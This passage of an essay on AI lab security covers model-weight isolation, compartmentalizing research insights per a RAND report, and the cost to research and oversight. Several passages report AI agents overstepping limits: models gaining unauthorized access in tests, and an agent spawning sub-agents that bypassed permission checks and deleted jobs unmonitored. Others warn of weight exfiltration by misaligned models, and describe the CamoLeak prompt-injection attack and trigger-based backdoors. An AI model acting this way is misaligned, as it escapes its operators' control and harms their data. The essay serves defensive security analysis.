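Progress toward full isolation has been slower. In May 2026, Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though these lacked matching physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027. The Task Force designed level 5 for companies approaching that point, but hopes only to make that level possible by 2028 or 2029.

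The law mainly requires companies to describe their protections. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that include how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a security level. Anthropic's legislative proposal (2026) would count any theft of a covered model's weights, or any malicious change to them, as a critical safety incident.

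### Tampering

Keeping weights secret does not protect them from tampering. An attacker might change a model without stealing it, for example so that it writes insecure code on a certain cue. Limiting outgoing data does not prevent this, because the harmful change comes in from outside. Keeping few copies can make the damage worse, since everything the company builds from an altered master copy inherits the change.

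RAND's 2024 report deliberately leaves this problem out and covers only theft, but Thiergart and colleagues include it. They propose holding all outside data in a separate area until the company has screened it for material planted to corrupt a model, though they admit that no known detection method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Two-person control is more useful here because it applies to changes as well as copying.

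Anthropic is working on another check called inference verification. Its prototype tests whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, and would catch someone who swapped in another model. It could not catch tampering during training, because Anthropic would be comparing the outputs with weights that were already corrupt.

### AI agents as insiders

Companies now also have to separate their secrets from AI agents, models that run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal of using AI to search its development records for worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. They expect defenses against attacks by states to cover much of this risk, and their first draft includes no measures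 specific to it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests.

A more ordinary accident inside Anthropic shows why least privilege matters for agents. According to the blogger's summary, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover the agents, so it learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm that.

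Agents are easier to restrict than people in one way. An agent can do its work without permission to read its own weights file, and the company can confine each task to a separate machine. In the level 5 design, agents therefore run their experiments outside the weight enclaves.

Two-person control is harder to apply to AI agents. Two employees who must both approve a change usually have different weaknesses, but two copies of one model have the same ones, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the other. A company that lets agents check each other's work therefore has reason to use different models or add a person, just as it has reason to buy its encryption devices from two manufacturers.

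## Protecting research ideas: project secrecy and what it costs

A company that keeps its weights safe can still lose the methods it used to train them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be a better network design, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a finished model run faster. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance. A thief with enough chips, data and engineers can use a stolen training method in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

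Some of the most valuable ideas take very little information to convey. Experts whom RAND consulted said that an idea like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limiting outgoing data works for a file of several terabytes, but it doesn't prevent leaks like these. A company can't keep its ideas in one guarded place, as it can its model weights, but it can limit how many people know each idea and how many ideas each person knows.

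### Aschenbrenner's warning

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies had to protect their ideas immediately, years before their weights would need equally strict protection. He wrote that GPT-4's weights would be of little use to China without the recipe behind them, but that researchers were already inventing the methods for far more powerful systems. He thought those methods could be as valuable as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power.

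He said that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that the companies did almost nothing to vet them or separate their projects. He proposed restricting access on a need-to-know basis. He guessed that only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any one breakthrough, even if many more needed the general idea, so the company could vet, separate and monitor those dozens. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though their employees could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

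Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can hardly check the prediction, because a successful theft may leave no public trace. He also expected Chinese companies to get stuck without American ideas. That looks doubtful because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones on several benchmarks with far less computing power.

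Critics objected to Aschenbrenner's premises more than to his security advice. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI was already separating some projects in 2024. In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people close to the company, described a policy called "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarizes that report, employees had access only to projects they were specifically cleared for. One was o1, codenamed Strawberry, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only people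 cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

Some employees found it almost impossible to work this way. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. An engineer who needed a single fact about o1 had to join the whole project or do without it. OpenAI could avoid slowing the engineer's work only by making the compartment larger. It later adjusted the rules but continued to compartmentalize its research.

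The release of R1 led OpenAI to tighten its security further. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and DeepSeek did not comment. Tents don't prevent distillation, because the copier only has to use the product. Tents also couldn't hide the basic idea of o1 once customers had the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Secrecy could delay competitors before the release, but afterwards it could protect only the details of how OpenAI had built o1.

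### RAND's study

RAND published its report on insights in July 2026. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defenses would help. The researchers kept the five security levels from RAND's earlier work on model weights and compared the two sets of ratings to find where a level was too weak or too strict.

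They list 44 kinds of attack, 38 of them carried over from the report on weights. The six new ones are mostly ways to learn something small:

- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
- drawing out secrets in friendly conversation
- getting them from former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks what it knows

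Looking over people's shoulders can be an easy way to get sensitive information. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers visited 46 companies and succeeded in 91% of their attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes.

The experts worried most about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and careless settings. They also agreed strongly that protecting insights requires compartmentalization, which the report calls "the central organizing principle for insight security". RAND leaves each company to decide where the boundaries go. A company might separate new network designs from methods for processing data, for example, or existing capabilities from future research plans.

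All of this is expert judgment, and RAND did not measure how many thefts compartments had prevented at any company. Four members of the panel were security engineers and three specialized in attacks that use human spies, while only one listed expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how a spy would get in than how much the security measures would hinder research.

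The report doesn't trace its central principle to Schneier. It cites him once, for a 2015 blog post about the NSA intercepting network equipment in transit, and doesn't cite *Beyond Fear*.

### A request for a training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg. One of its teams has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen works on another team, which chooses training data, and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data.

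Without compartments, she asks a colleague for the recipe on Slack, a workplace chat service. He pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she saves it to her laptop. An attacker who gets into the laptop or any of those employees' accounts gains an idea worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. FrontierOrg has no record of who has read the recipe.

At level 1, the company encrypts its communications, requires more than a password to log in, and keeps logs. But any employee can open any team's files, so Dr. Chen reads the recipe where it is stored. An attacker who takes over one employee's account can also read the recipe, along with every other team's ideas.

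At level 2, she no longer has access to those files. Her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An attacker who takes over her account gets the summary and her own team's work, but not the recipe. This protection depends on managers' discretion, since a more generous team leader might have sent everything.

At Level 3, the boundary is formal. The recipe belongs to a compartment codenamed ALPINE, and Dr. Chen's team belongs to SUMMIT. Someone cleared for ALPINE summarizes the recipe without the techniques and sends the summary through a monitored channel. The transfer raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. An attacker who controls all of SUMMIT's systems still gets only the summary of the recipe. An insider who asks one compartment after another for material leaves a record of those requests.

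At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. The report claims that an attacker with full control of SUMMIT's servers would learn "nothing about ALPINE". The claim is slightly too strong, because the summary is on those servers. The attacker could not decrypt the recipe, however.

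At level 5, the teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device. The compartments share no network or suppliers, so one flawed product is less likely to expose both. An attacker has to run a separate operation against each compartment, and a recruited employee can betray only one.

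Level 2 makes the biggest difference against an attacker who has only Dr. Chen's account, and it has few drawbacks. From level 2 to level 5, that attacker gets roughly the same material, which is her team's work and a summary. The higher levels make the boundary harder to break for someone with more than one stolen account. At level 3, for example, the company's identity system controls who can enter each compartment, so an attacker who controlled that system might be able to enter them all. Separate keys at level 4 reduce that danger.

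Whatever the level, anyone who helped write the recipe still knows it and could describe it to a competitor, as Klaus Fuchs described the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

The example also makes compartments look like less of a hindrance than they can be, because Dr. Chen knows what to ask. Szilard complained that the Manhattan Project's scientists did not know which facts in other compartments they needed. A researcher at level 5 may not know that a more efficient recipe exists. Even when she asks, whoever writes the summary has to guess which details matter to her work, and she can't check what is missing.

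### Slower research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to disturb research very little and level 3 to cause noticeable friction. Level 4 bans Wi-Fi in the secure buildings, restricts foreign travel, and requires the staff with the most sensitive access to report relationships that might expose them to pressure. At level 5, nobody may work on insights remotely, staff may have to live on site, and people in one of the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other. They say this last rule is particularly hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from several fields.

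RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against capable attackers, and that it was expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas were worth the expense. Some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most experts from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

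Aschenbrenner had answered the complaint that security slows research in 2024. He wrote that a company that slows itself by 10% may fall behind its American competitors, but if they all accept the delay, the country keeps a lead that theft would otherwise erase. He also thought that companies would suffer less from tightening security gradually than from having the government force them to do it in a crisis. His argument assumes that everything would be lost without the security, and that the security works.

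How long an idea stays exclusive matters just as much. Suppose security slows a company by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and a theft would give a rival ideas it would otherwise need a year to find. Counting only the company's lead, the security is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of that theft by more than 10 percentage points. If the rival would find the ideas within three months anyway, the security has to cut the chance by more than 40 points. If the rival needs only a month, even perfect security loses the company more time than it saves. RAND says that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, so a company has reason to put the strictest compartments around a few long-lived ideas and leave the rest fairly open.

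*Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025) argues that security strong enough to stop state attackers would greatly slow AI safety research, along with work on more capable models.

### AI assistants that cross compartments

Dr. Chen might also ask an AI coding assistant instead of a colleague. If the company has trained the assistant on all its code, or lets it search everything, the assistant may suggest part of the recipe to her without anyone intending a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such an assistant has broader permissions than any individual user. The NSA's administrators had similar access when Snowden was one of them, but an assistant can also pass on what it has read to anyone who asks.

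An attacker can exploit this. In 2025 researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant. They extracted source code and passwords from other people's private files by feeding the assistant hidden instructions.

RAND recommends that from level 2 a company review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary. At level 4, it recommends banning assistants that send code to outside vendors. But an assistant that runs on the company's own machines can still carry ideas from ALPINE to SUMMIT. If it searches for files when someone asks a question, the company can have it check that person's permissions first. If it learned the recipe in training, there is no file to check, so a separate assistant for each compartment is safer. The teams would then lose an assistant that can notice when one group has already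 solved another's problem.

Security specialists at AI companies also told RAND they feared that someone could poison a model's training data so that the model would leak secrets when it encountered a certain phrase or date. Anthropic researchers have shown that part of this is possible by training a model to write insecure code when the year changed. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The experiment involved inserting flaws in code, not stealing secrets, so the full attack is still not a known method.

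### Who can check the work

Compartments also hide problems from people who might object. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) predicts that when a company first builds AI that matches the best humans at every mental task, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff will know about it. A few dozen people would then have to decide whether the system was trustworthy. The essay predicts that they would get it wrong, because they would be hurried and have reasons to believe everything was fine. They would also hold enormous power if the system worked.

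The author used to think that openness would make a race between companies worse, but came to believe that they would race anyway. The essay proposes that companies publish what their best internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe. Companies would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the companies' internal models, while keeping the weights secret.

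One objection is that publication also helps foreign governments and criminals. The essay argues that China will probably learn most of the same information by spying, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. That argument is weak when a company's secrecy works. A better one is that outsiders can judge much of a system's behavior without knowing how to build it. A company could publish test results for the model that used Dr. Chen's recipe and keep the recipe in ALPINE. The separation isn't perfect, since RAND notes that published results can reveal something about a model's design, and reviewers may need to know how a model was trained to understand why it misbehaves.

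Employees are another check, but they can object only to what they know about. When a hacker breached OpenAI, the company told its staff but not the public, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. Employees then complained that OpenAI was not doing enough to protect its data from foreign governments. Under stricter compartmentalization, fewer of them might have known enough to complain.

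RAND includes whistleblower protection from level 2 upward, requiring that staff be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without reprisal. The measure doesn't mention concerns about whether a model is dangerous. Other measures could discourage people from speaking up. At level 3, staff would sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. At level 4, the company would monitor the communications of people with critical insights and review anything staff publish that might touch on sensitive work. By contrast, *Training AGI in Secret* says employees should be free to criticize their company's safety case in public without anyone vetting their posts first.

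A company could give a few safety reviewers access to every compartment. They could then see how the parts of a system fit together, but they would also be the people a spy most wanted to recruit. RAND's level 5 forbids such access to the most sensitive compartments. Putting a separate reviewer in each compartment avoids that risk, but if a danger came from combining one team's training recipe with another team's data, each reviewer would see only half of it.
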